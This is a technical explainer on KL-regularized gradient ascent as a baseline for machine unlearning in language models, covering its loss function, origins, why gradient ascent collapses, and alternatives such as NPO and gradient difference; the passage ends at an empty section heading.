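# KL-regularized gradient ascent as a machine unlearning baseline

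## The method, its loss function and its origin

KL-regularized gradient ascent (GA+KL) is a machine unlearning method meant to make a trained language model forget a chosen part of its training data without changing the rest of its behaviour. It briefly trains the model further using a loss with two terms. One term makes the model worse at predicting the text it should forget, and the other penalizes any change in its predictions on text it should keep. Since early 2024, GA+KL has served mostly as a simple baseline that newer methods are expected to outperform.

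People want unlearning because language models memorize their training data. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. European law lets individuals ask a company to delete their data, and this arguably covers a model that can recite the data. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that copyright holders have a similar complaint, and its benchmark uses news articles and the Harry Potter books.

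Deleting the data and training a new model from scratch on the rest is sure to work, because the new model is never trained on the deleted data. But training a large model costs millions of dollars, and companies keep receiving deletion requests. Lee and colleagues note that a company has 30 days to act on each one. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model, and researchers usually judge the result against a retrained model. They can still make this comparison on a small scale by briefly training two copies of a model on new material, leaving the part to be forgotten out of the second copy's training.

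The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence unlearning should remove. The *retain set* contains examples on which the model's behavior should not change. The *original model* is the model before unlearning.

### Next-token loss and KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Ordinary training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss, while gradient ascent changes them to raise it. The method is notorious for making models collapse, which happens because the loss has no upper limit.

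The next-token loss depends on a single probability, that of the correct token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. For distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary it is

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where v runs over all tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "Paris", "London" and "Rome", and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after some prompt. If the model under training gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.09. If it gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so that Rome has taken the place of Paris, the divergence is about 1.17. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

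### The loss

The standard form of GA+KL comes from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. With simpler symbols, their formula is

$$J(\theta) = -\,\ell(F;\theta) + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=2}^{|x|} KL\big(p_{0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

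Training minimizes J(θ), where θ is the model's weights. F is the forget set, and ℓ(F; θ) is the average next-token loss on it. Each example in F is a question with its answer, and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Because of the minus sign, a larger loss on the forget set makes J(θ) smaller, so minimizing J(θ) involves gradient ascent on that loss.

The rest of the formula is the KL term. R is the retain set, |R| the number of examples in it, x one of those examples and |x| its length in tokens. x_{<t} is all the tokens of x before position t, and t starts at 2 because nothing comes before the first token. Given x_{<t}, the original model's distribution over the next token is p_0, and that of the model being trained is p_θ. The KL term is therefore the average distance between the two models' predictions at each position in the retained text. As written, it covers the questions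 as well as the answers.

The formula has no coefficient that sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. Both terms enter with a weight of one.

### One training step

In practice, a program goes through the forget set in batches and repeats the following:

1. It takes a batch of forget examples, 32 of them in TOFU, computes the current model's average loss on the answers and reverses the sign.
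2. It draws retain examples at random, no more than there are forget examples. The work then grows with the size of the forget set and not with that of the whole training set.
3. It runs the retain examples through the original model, whose weights stay frozen, and keeps the predicted distribution at every position.
4. It runs the same examples through the current model and averages the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.
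5. It adds the results of steps 1 and 4, computes the gradient of the sum and updates the current model's weights.

At the first step, the current model and the original model are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and only the ascent term moves the weights. The KL term affects the updates only once the model's predictions on the retained text have drifted from the original's. Training is short, so this leaves few steps for the KL term to act. Maini and colleagues make five passes over the forget set, or about 60 updates for their largest set of 400 question–answer pairs.

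The frozen model requires extra time and memory, though the amounts are negligible compared with retraining. Lee and colleagues timed one update of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight A40 graphics processors, with 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each. Gradient ascent alone took 4.14 seconds. Gradient difference, which pairs ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, took 6.05 seconds, and GA+KL took 7.58. The extra pass through the frozen model therefore adds about 1.5 seconds, or a quarter, to the time for gradient difference. A frozen copy of a model that size also takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, though it needs no room for gradients.

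### Where the method came from

Gradient ascent was first applied to language models without a retain term. Jang and colleagues took GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and reversed the training objective on 200-token passages that the models had memorized. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduces, on average, text it has never seen. The larger models lost little or no performance on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. However, forgetting many passages at once substantially hurt general ability, and the remedy was to forget them in smaller groups, one after another.

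The KL term has a precedent in image classification. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) freeze the original classifier as a "teacher" and train a copy, the "student", to differ from it only on the forget set. They first pushed the student's predictions away from the teacher's on that set, but this also lowered accuracy on the retained images. So they added a KL term that keeps the student close to the teacher on the retain set, along with ordinary training on the same images. Their method, SCRUB, differs from GA+KL in its forget term, which is also a KL divergence, but one that training increases. It also alternates between updates on the forget set and updates on the retain set, because combining the two in one update made the loss oscillate.

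In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (October 2023), Yao, Xu and Liu combined three terms in a loss for language models. The first is gradient ascent on unwanted answers. The second trains the model to give random, unrelated answers to the same prompts. The third is a KL term that keeps the model's predictions on "normal" data close to those of the original model. Yao and colleagues had found that without such a term, after about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent, a model answered ordinary questions with nonsense too.

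TOFU followed in January 2024 with the ascent and KL terms but no random answers. Maini and colleagues cite no source for this baseline, so its descent from the three-part loss is an inference from the formulas. The formulas match closely, including the order of the two models in the KL divergence, but the weighting differs. When Yao and colleagues ran their method without random answers in the harmful-answer experiment, they gave the KL term between 2 and 20 times the weight of the ascent term. With random answers, they gave ascent twice the weight of the KL term on two of their three models. The runs without random answers favoured preservation in a way that the later baseline does not, although the ratios do not carry over exactly because Yao and colleagues summed their losses over tokens and TOFU averages them.

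### The harmful-answer experiment

That experiment amounts to an early test of GA+KL, although Yao and colleagues label the relevant row "GA" in their results table. They describe it as plain gradient ascent, meaning that they switched off the random-answer loss, but their appendix lists a KL weight of 1 for the same runs.

The forget data were harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the normal data were factual questions and answers from TruthfulQA. The authors deliberately used the same format for both because they found that when the formats differ, a model can learn to choose its response by the prompt's format and never unlearn the harmful content. They ran unlearning for 1,000 batches on each of three models, then tested the models on 200 prompts of each kind and used a moderation model to flag harmful replies. They measured diversity as the share of unique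 tokens in a reply.

| Model | Harmful rate, prompts used in unlearning | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Diversity, prompts used in unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47% → 1% | 53% → 3% | 0.787 → 0.118 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% → 1.5% | 52.5% → 4% | 0.823 → 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% → 2% | 51.5% → 1% | 0.355 → 0.953 |

After unlearning, the models gave almost no harmful answers, even to prompts outside the unlearning data. They mostly produced blank space or meaningless strings instead. The two OPT models scored low on diversity because more than 80% of their output repeated a single character. Llama 2's high diversity score does not show that its output made sense, since a string of unrelated tokens would also score well.

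Answers to normal questions degraded less. Their average score from a reward model, which rates the quality of replies, fell from −3.60 to −3.84 for OPT-1.3B after unlearning, and from −3.34 to −4.25 for Llama 2. This is fairly weak evidence that the models kept their general ability, because the test questions came from TruthfulQA, the same dataset used for the KL term during training.

The authors knew the method produced nonsense and accepted it. They assumed a developer who has examples of bad answers, no examples of good ones, and little money. They argued that such a developer should first stop the harm, which a blank reply does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model towards answers people prefer, reduced OPT-1.3B's harmful replies to 4% with a diversity of 0.868, but it needed good examples and about fifty times the computing time. The trade-off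 seems reasonable under those assumptions.

### A different goal

Yao and colleagues wanted the model's output to move as far as possible from the unwanted answer. After the loss on the harmful examples had risen sharply, they kept training for three to five times as many batches because the model was still giving harmful replies. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues instead want a model that behaves as if it had learned only the retain set. If asked what genre an invented novelist writes in, such a model will make a fluent guess, probably a wrong one. A blank reply is therefore a failure in TOFU, because no retrained model would give it, although it would have been a success in the harmful-answer experiment.

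Overshooting also matters for privacy. Kurmanji and colleagues had already argued that the right amount of forgetting depends on the purpose. Removing a bias calls for as much error on the forget set as possible, but protecting a person's privacy calls for error only as high as a retrained model's, because an abnormally high error can reveal that the example was deleted. They therefore added a "rewind" step, which measures the fully unlearned model's error on similar images it never trained on, then goes back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) makes the same case against maximizing the loss and proposes matching the model's behaviour on forget data to its behaviour on data it has never seen.

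The GA+KL loss contains no information about how a retrained model would treat the forget set. The ascent term raises the loss on that set without a target, and the KL term keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on other text. GA+KL therefore lands near the retrained model only if training happens to stop at the right moment. Because TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, a poor score on it is consistent with the fall in harmful answers that Yao and colleagues measured.

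### Names

TOFU calls the method "KL Minimization", which is misleading because the forgetting comes from the ascent term. Lee and colleagues call it GA_KLR, for gradient ascent with KL divergence on the retain set, and other papers use "KL". *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software library that brings several benchmarks together, doesn't list the method separately. Its list of nine algorithms has one entry for ascent plus a retain loss, "GradDiff", with an adjustable weight on each part and ordinary next-token loss as the retain loss in the published formula. A sample configuration file for a hypothetical method makes the type of retain loss a setting. Anyone comparing GradDiff results across papers should check which retain loss each paper used.

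## The gradient ascent term and why it causes collapse

The ascent term does all of the forgetting in GA+KL, and it is also the source of the damage. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to the whole answer y after the question x, which is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens. Leaving aside the averaging over tokens, the term is

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

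where the average runs over the forget set F. Ordinary training has a floor, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the loss therefore cannot fall below zero. The ascent loss has none. It is −23 when the answer's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and −230 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Long after the model has stopped giving the answer, another training step can still lower the loss by making the answer even less likely.

### The push on a forgotten token

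A language model computes a score z_v, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u). For the correct token y this gives ln p_y = z_y − ln Σ_u exp(z_u). Differentiating yields

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y).$$

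Minimizing the ascent loss therefore pushes the correct token's logit down with a strength of 1 − p_y.

| Probability of the correct token | Ascent loss, ln p | Push on its logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.999 |

In ordinary training, the push has the same size but the opposite sign, so it shrinks as the model learns the token. In gradient ascent, it grows as the model forgets the token, then stays close to its maximum of 1. If a model has memorized an answer with a probability of 0.995 per token, the push starts at only 0.005 and can grow 200-fold.

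Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same problem differently. They write the gradient of ln p as 1/p times the gradient of p, and attribute excessive unlearning to the factor 1/p, which becomes very large as p falls. The two accounts agree because the gradient of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), and multiplying it by 1/p leaves 1 − p. The gradient on the logit therefore never exceeds 1, but it doesn't shrink to zero as p falls, so the updates continue.

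The second derivative shows where the lost probability goes. Ascent raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely wrong token gains the most, whether or not it makes sense in the sentence. This may explain why models in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) became more confident after ascent-based unlearning. The entropy of their first-token predictions, which measures how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary, dropped sharply, and they put high probability on irrelevant tokens.

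### How the damage reaches other text

The weights that produce the forgotten answer also produce everything else. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give a simple estimate of the effect. Let g_F and g_R be the gradients of the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set and the retain set. An ascent step with learning rate η changes the weights by ηg_F, and to first order the retain loss then changes by

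$$\Delta \ell_R \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_R \rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and the step damages the retained text, while perpendicular gradients leave it unaffected. The estimate holds for one small step. Kim and colleagues use it only to predict the direction and relative size of the effects.

They also measured the damage directly, using a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 fictional authors from TOFU. They ran plain gradient ascent on five of the ten facts about each author. After 60 steps, the average token probability on those answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.31. It had fallen to 0.62 on the remaining five facts about the same authors, only slightly lower than the 0.66 on facts about other authors. Ascent had removed the exact answers it was given and had also damaged the model in general.

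In a second run, they expanded the forget set with facts the model had never learned. The model forgot the original five facts about as well (0.29), but its probability on other authors' facts fell to 0.41. The 1 − p rule may be one reason. Unknown text has a low probability to begin with, so gradient ascent pushes hard on it from the first step although there is nothing to erase. Kim and colleagues also found that the gradient of unknown text overlapped far more with the retain gradient than the gradient of memorized text did.

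Wang and colleagues tracked similar inner products through about 60 steps of ascent on TOFU, with Llama 2 7B. The harm to retained data was about as large as the effect on the forget set and changed in the same way over time, peaking between steps 20 and 40. The harm was greatest in the first eleven layers, which they associate with general knowledge. The damage had already accumulated by the time the inner products returned to nearly zero.

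Simpler models help explain which text suffers. For linear regression, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that the damage from ascent concentrates on retained examples whose inputs are aligned with the forgotten one. A forget set chosen at random resembles the rest of the data, so worse performance on it means worse performance on test data too (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., *Ascent Fails to Forget*, 2025). The same paper shows that in logistic regression, combining ascent with ordinary training on the retain set can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning.

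The direction of ascent is sometimes right. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size can unlearn an example in small networks. The right size depends on the example's weight in the trained solution, which nobody can read directly from a large language model. In practice, people take many steps instead.

### The course of a collapse

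Yao and colleagues kept running plain gradient ascent on harmful answers with OPT-1.3B, and after about 200 batches the loss on those answers had passed 60. Their formula sums the loss over an answer's tokens, so a loss of 60 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ for the whole answer. The model still gave harmful replies to harmful prompts, probably because the loss measures the probability of one particular wording, and there are many other ways to write a harmful reply.

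After about 1,000 batches, the replies to the same prompts contained only whitespace. Some replies to ordinary questions were nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, a model repeated "### Answer:" over and over. Another reply confused a businessman connected to the Rockefellers with President Lyndon Johnson. So the forget loss was a poor guide to when to stop.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named this failure "catastrophic collapse" and described how it unfolds on TOFU. The model first moves closer to the retrained model on the forget set, then overshoots. Its general ability drops to zero, its predictions move rapidly away from the original model's, and its answers turn to gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, the best point to stop was the sixth update, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern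 for predicting that point on a new task. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, also saw general ability collapse within tens of steps of ascent.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a replacement for the ascent loss. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of answers of which people prefer one. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

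$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here π_0 is the original model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A forget set supplies only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the term with y_w, treated each forget answer as y_l and doubled the constant in front, which gives

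$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Because of the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss falls toward a lower bound of zero as the answer's probability approaches zero. Without the 1, the expression would be the ascent loss, apart from constants, and would fall toward minus infinity.

The gradient of NPO is the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

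$$\nabla L_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[W\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y|x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

At the start, the two models are identical, so r = 1, W = 1, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. The weight then falls as the model forgets the answer, as shown below for β = 0.1.

| Fall in the answer's probability | r^β | W |
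|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| by a factor of 10⁵ | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| by a factor of 10¹⁰ | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| by a factor of 10²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.02 |

These factors are less extreme than they look because they apply to the whole answer. A factor of 10¹⁰ spread evenly over 50 tokens is only 1.6 per token, which lowers each token's probability from 0.995 to about 0.63. For a long answer, the push can therefore weaken by four fifths while the model still gives every token a probability above one half.

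β controls how quickly the weight shrinks as the probability falls. With β = 1, the weight is down to 0.18 when the probability has fallen by a factor of 10. As β goes to 0, r^β goes to 1 for any fixed r, so the weight also goes to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for the gradient and, after subtracting a constant, for the loss.

The weight also changes which examples dominate the updates. Wang and colleagues found that it tends to be larger for examples the model can forget with little harm to its performance on retained data, although some of these examples received small weights. They got better results by computing a separate weight for each token.

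### How fast the two losses diverge

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares the two losses in logistic regression with two classes. There are n forget examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and training takes t gradient steps with step size η. Up to constant factors, the distance from the starting weights grows as

$$\text{GA: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{C\eta t}{n}\right),$$

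where C does not depend on t. Ten times as many steps take gradient ascent ten times as far, while NPO moves only a roughly fixed extra distance once t is large. The logarithm comes from the weight W. When an example's logit has moved by s, the weight has shrunk roughly in proportion to exp(−βs), so s grows at that rate, and the solution of this equation is a logarithm.

The theorem assumes that n is no larger than the number of input dimensions and that the inputs are linearly independent. The starting weights must be bounded, the inputs must be neither too long nor too short, and any two of them must be nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of at most a constant divided by n. The result for NPO also needs η ≤ 1.

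The theorem's setting differs greatly from GA+KL on a language model. It has no retain set or KL term, and it assumes nearly perpendicular inputs, while texts in the same language share far more. The theorem also measures distance by the change in the model's logits on the forget examples, so it doesn't cover damage to other text. It does show that the fading weight greatly slows divergence in a setting where both losses diverge.

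Both do diverge, because NPO's loss could reach its minimum only at a probability of exactly zero, which no finite logits can produce. NPO therefore delays collapse but doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues found that NPO's effect on retained data was much milder than gradient ascent's but still harmful, and concluded that NPO still needs a retain term. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports that one NPO model trained to forget hazardous biology followed 0% of the test instructions, compared with 99% for the original model.

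### Other replacements for the ascent loss

The most direct fix is to weight the ascent loss on each token by p^α, where α is a positive constant. Wang and colleagues call this weighted gradient ascent. If the weight is held fixed during each step, the push becomes p^α(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model forgets the token. For α = 1, the push is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.001 at the three probabilities in the first table.

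*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ascent loss and mixes in losses on "normal" examples, which are either similar texts or safe answers such as "I don't know". A smoothing rate sets the weights. The added losses turn the update away from the pure ascent direction, but the ascent loss keeps a positive weight, so the total loss still has no guaranteed lower bound.

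*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces JensUn, which replaces gradient ascent with training the model to answer forget questions with a fixed string, "No idea". Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output and that target. This is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Early updates are also small. When the target token has a probability of 0.001, the absolute values of the gradients on the logits sum to about 0.007, compared with 2 for a KL divergence to the same target. However, because JensUn trains the model to refuse, it does not suit a developer who wants to imitate retraining without the forget data.

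*BLADE* (2026) adds a stopping point. Its loss raises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set until the entropy reaches a chosen level. At or above that level, the gradient is exactly zero.

Unlearning can be incomplete when the loss stops pushing down tokens that are already unlikely. Yin and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3, measuring the margin between the log-probability of the correct token and that of its strongest competitor. In 41 of 42 cases, this margin stayed higher than in the retrained model. The one exception was a gradient-difference model whose general ability had collapsed. For every method, fine-tuning on 20 forget examples brought back much of the other forgotten material. Yin and colleagues attribute this partly to losses such as NPO and JensUn, whose push disappears once a token is unlikely, so that the retain term determines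 where training settles. Gradient ascent keeps pushing past that point, but nothing in its loss stops it at the retrained model's level.

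## The KL term compared with gradient difference

The ascent loss has no stopping point of its own, so unless someone ends training early, only the retain term can hold it back. The main alternative to the KL term is ordinary training on the retain set, which gives the method called gradient difference. Maini and colleagues credit it to a 2022 paper by Liu and co-authors and write its loss as

$$J_{GD}(\theta) = -\,\ell(F;\theta) + \ell(R;\theta),$$

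where ℓ(R; θ) is the average next-token loss, or cross-entropy, on the retain set. Unlike the KL term, it leaves out the questions.

### Correct tokens and copied distributions

The two retain terms set different targets for each prediction. Their gradients on the logit of token v are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y], \qquad \frac{\partial\, KL(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v) - p_0(v),$$

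where y is the token that comes next in the retained text, and 1[v = y] is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. Cross-entropy pulls the model towards certainty about y. The KL term pulls it back to the probabilities that the original model gave.

Suppose again that the original model gives "Paris", "London" and "Rome" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the retained text continues with "Paris". At the first step, before unlearning has done any damage, the cross-entropy term already raises the logit of "Paris", with a gradient of magnitude 0.3, while the KL term has zero gradient. If unlearning later swaps the probabilities of "London" and "Rome", the cross-entropy stays at 0.36 because "Paris" still has probability 0.7, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.07.

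Gradient difference can therefore keep learning the retain set while it forgets, and may end up better on that text than the original model. GA+KL can at best match the original model there. Maini and colleagues saw a pattern that fits this. Under gradient difference, model utility (TOFU's combined score for everything outside the forget set) first dropped sharply, then gradually recovered. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model matches a retrained one on the forget set, rose and then decayed. They saw the same pattern in a method that trains the model to answer "I do not know", which also uses cross-entropy on the retain set. They did not list GA+KL among the methods that showed it.

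How much the two targets differ depends on the text. If the original model has memorized a retained answer and assigns each of its tokens a probability of 0.995, its distribution is almost the same as certainty about the correct token, and the two terms update the model in nearly the same way. On ordinary prose, where several continuations are plausible, the terms differ a great deal.

### The first update and small changes

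Because the KL term and its gradient start at zero, the first update is pure ascent whatever weight the term has. For a small change Δ in the weights, the penalty is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_0(\cdot|x)}\big[\nabla \ln p_0(v|x)\,\nabla \ln p_0(v|x)^{\top}\big].$$

The matrix H is the Fisher information on the retained inputs. It measures how strongly the model's predictions on those inputs change when the weights move in each direction. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) uses this approximation to analyse unlearning with a KL term. The pull back towards the original weights is HΔ, so it grows in proportion to how far the weights have moved. There is no pull against movement in directions that leave the retained predictions unchanged.

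The KL term leaves many directions free to second order. Each position in a retained text can add at most V − 1 independent directions to H, where V is the vocabulary size. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so a batch of 32 texts of 100 tokens, with 3,200 positions, covers at most about 100 million directions. The model has seven billion parameters, so any one update leaves at least 98% of directions free to second order. Other batches constrain other directions, but a direction that no retained text constrains stays free throughout training.

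In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model towards a refusal string with a KL forget loss. The quality of the model's replies dropped early and never recovered. The researchers attribute this to the retain term's gradient, which is zero at the start of training, when the forget loss's gradient is already almost at full strength.

Ascent on memorized text starts with a push far below its maximum. TOFU uses AdamW, which rescales gradients, so a weak push does not guarantee a small step, but TOFU also raises the learning rate gradually over the first epoch. The serious imbalance in GA+KL comes later, when the ascent push nears its maximum. The KL term can push equally hard on a retained prediction only when that prediction has no overlap with the original model's.

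### A one-parameter illustration

An invented model with a single parameter z shows how the balance can fail in both directions. Let the forget answer have probability σ(z) and a retained answer have probability σ(z/2), where σ is the logistic function from the NPO loss. The shared z stands in for shared weights. Training starts at z ≈ 4.4, where the retained answer has a probability of 0.9 and the forget answer 0.988. With a weight λ on the KL term, the loss is

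$$J(z) = \ln \sigma(z) + \lambda\, KL\big((0.9,\,0.1)\,\|\,(\sigma(z/2),\,1-\sigma(z/2))\big),$$

and its slope is

$$J'(z) = \big[1 - \sigma(z)\big] - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big[0.9 - \sigma(z/2)\big].$$

A positive slope drives z down. At the start it is 0.012 for every λ, because the second bracket is zero.

| λ | Shape of the loss | Forget answer | Retained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls without limit as z falls | → 0 | → 0 |
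| 1.5 | dip at z ≈ 3.8, hump at z ≈ 1.8, then falls without limit | 0.979 in the dip | 0.872 in the dip |
| 3 | single minimum at z ≈ 4.2 | 0.985 | 0.890 |

With λ = 1 the model collapses and loses both answers. With λ = 3 the model under-unlearns, because training stops almost where it began and the forget answer stays nearly as likely as before. With λ = 1.5 the outcome depends on the step size. Small steps settle in a local minimum, but one step large enough to cross the barrier beside it ends in collapse. No value of λ gives a stable point with a forget probability between 0.2 and 0.95.

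The Fisher approximation closely predicts the resting point at λ = 3 but fails to predict the collapse at λ = 1. The Fisher information for z is 0.9 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.0225. Dividing the initial slope by 3 × 0.0225 predicts that z stops 0.18 below its starting value, at 4.21, close to the exact answer of 4.18. For λ = 1, the same calculation predicts a stop at about 3.85, but z never stops. The approximation treats the ascent push as constant, but the push grows towards 1 as the answer becomes less likely, while the pull from the KL term can never exceed 0.45λ. The loss therefore has no lower bound when λ is below about 2.2.

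With a weight of one, gradient difference instead makes the forget answer in this model more likely than before. Cross-entropy on the retained answer contributes −0.05 to the initial slope, which outweighs the 0.012 from ascent, so z rises.

Real models have many parameters, so they can reach results between these outcomes. Suppose we add a second parameter u, so that the forget answer's probability is σ(z + u) while the retained answer still depends on z alone. With λ = 20, training can drive the forget answer's probability to zero by lowering u, and the retained answer's probability settles at 0.8. The same weight would have blocked almost all forgetting in the one-parameter model. However, u may also affect the model's predictions on text outside the retain set.

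### What changes the strength of the KL term

The KL weight is the most direct control, and it is usually left at one. Yao and colleagues are an exception in their harmful-answer experiment and in another on false answers, where the ratio of the KL weight to the ascent weight ran from 1 for OPT-1.3B to 10 for Llama 2. Only the ratio matters much, because AdamW cancels any scaling applied equally to both terms.

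Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight for NPO with cross-entropy on the retain set, while forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. As the weight rose from 0 to 5, model utility kept rising, but forget quality improved only up to a weight of about 2 and then fell. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the forget term removes the facts, which is how a retrained model behaves. To forget 50% and 90% of the data, they used weights of 5 and 12. These values may not apply to GA+KL, since NPO's forgetting gradient fades during training and gradient ascent's does not, but they suggest that a fixed weight of one is arbitrary.

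Switching between summing and averaging the losses over tokens can change the balance between the KL term and ascent, even if their weights stay the same. With the sums that Yao and colleagues use, a 200-token text counts about ten times as much as a 20-token one, while with TOFU's averages they count equally. If the retained texts are four times as long as the forget answers, switching from averages to sums makes the KL term four times as strong relative to ascent.

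The choice of retained text matters too. When the forget set was passages from *Harry Potter*, Yao and colleagues used other books as normal data to keep the formats alike. Maini and colleagues suggest using text close in meaning to the forget set. When they used gradient difference to unlearn 5% of the invented authors, answers about the remaining ones suffered most, answers about real authors less, and answers about general facts hardly at all. Retained text close to the forget set tests the directions in which ascent does its damage, but for the same reason it hinders the forgetting, as the retained answer does in the one-parameter model.

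GA+KL always measures change from the original model, so the KL penalty tends to grow as training moves the model away from it. Klochkov's method instead moves the reference model slowly towards the current one. With a small weight on the forget loss, the updates then approximate −H⁻¹ times the gradient of that loss, which is called natural gradient descent. These updates favour directions in which retained predictions barely change, and they can continue further because the reference model moves too.

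### Which model comes first in the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers differ in which model they put first. Yao and colleagues put the original model first, as does TOFU. Zhang and colleagues, Klochkov, and Wang and colleagues put the current model first. The order makes no difference near the start, because both versions have the same Fisher approximation, but they differ once the model has drifted.

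With the original model first, the penalty is large when the current model assigns low probability to a token that was likely under the original. Yao and colleagues chose this order because it forces the unlearned model to cover everything the original covered. With the current model first, the penalty is large when the current model assigns high probability to a token that was very unlikely under the original. Two changes to the three-word example show the contrast.

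| Original probabilities | Probabilities after unlearning | Original first | Current first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 0.7, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.46 |

In the first row, the model now gives little probability to its alternatives. In the second, it has moved probability to an implausible word, as happens when a model begins to produce gibberish. There, the KL term is about four times as large with the current model first.

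With the current model first, however, the KL penalty can never exceed −ln of the smallest probability that the original model gave to any token. In the one-parameter model this limit is ln 10, about 2.3, so the ascent loss eventually outweighs the penalty for every λ. Training with small steps could still stop at a local minimum near the start. With the original model first, the penalty keeps growing as z falls, and a λ above 2.2 is enough to keep the total loss bounded below.

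### What the retain set leaves out

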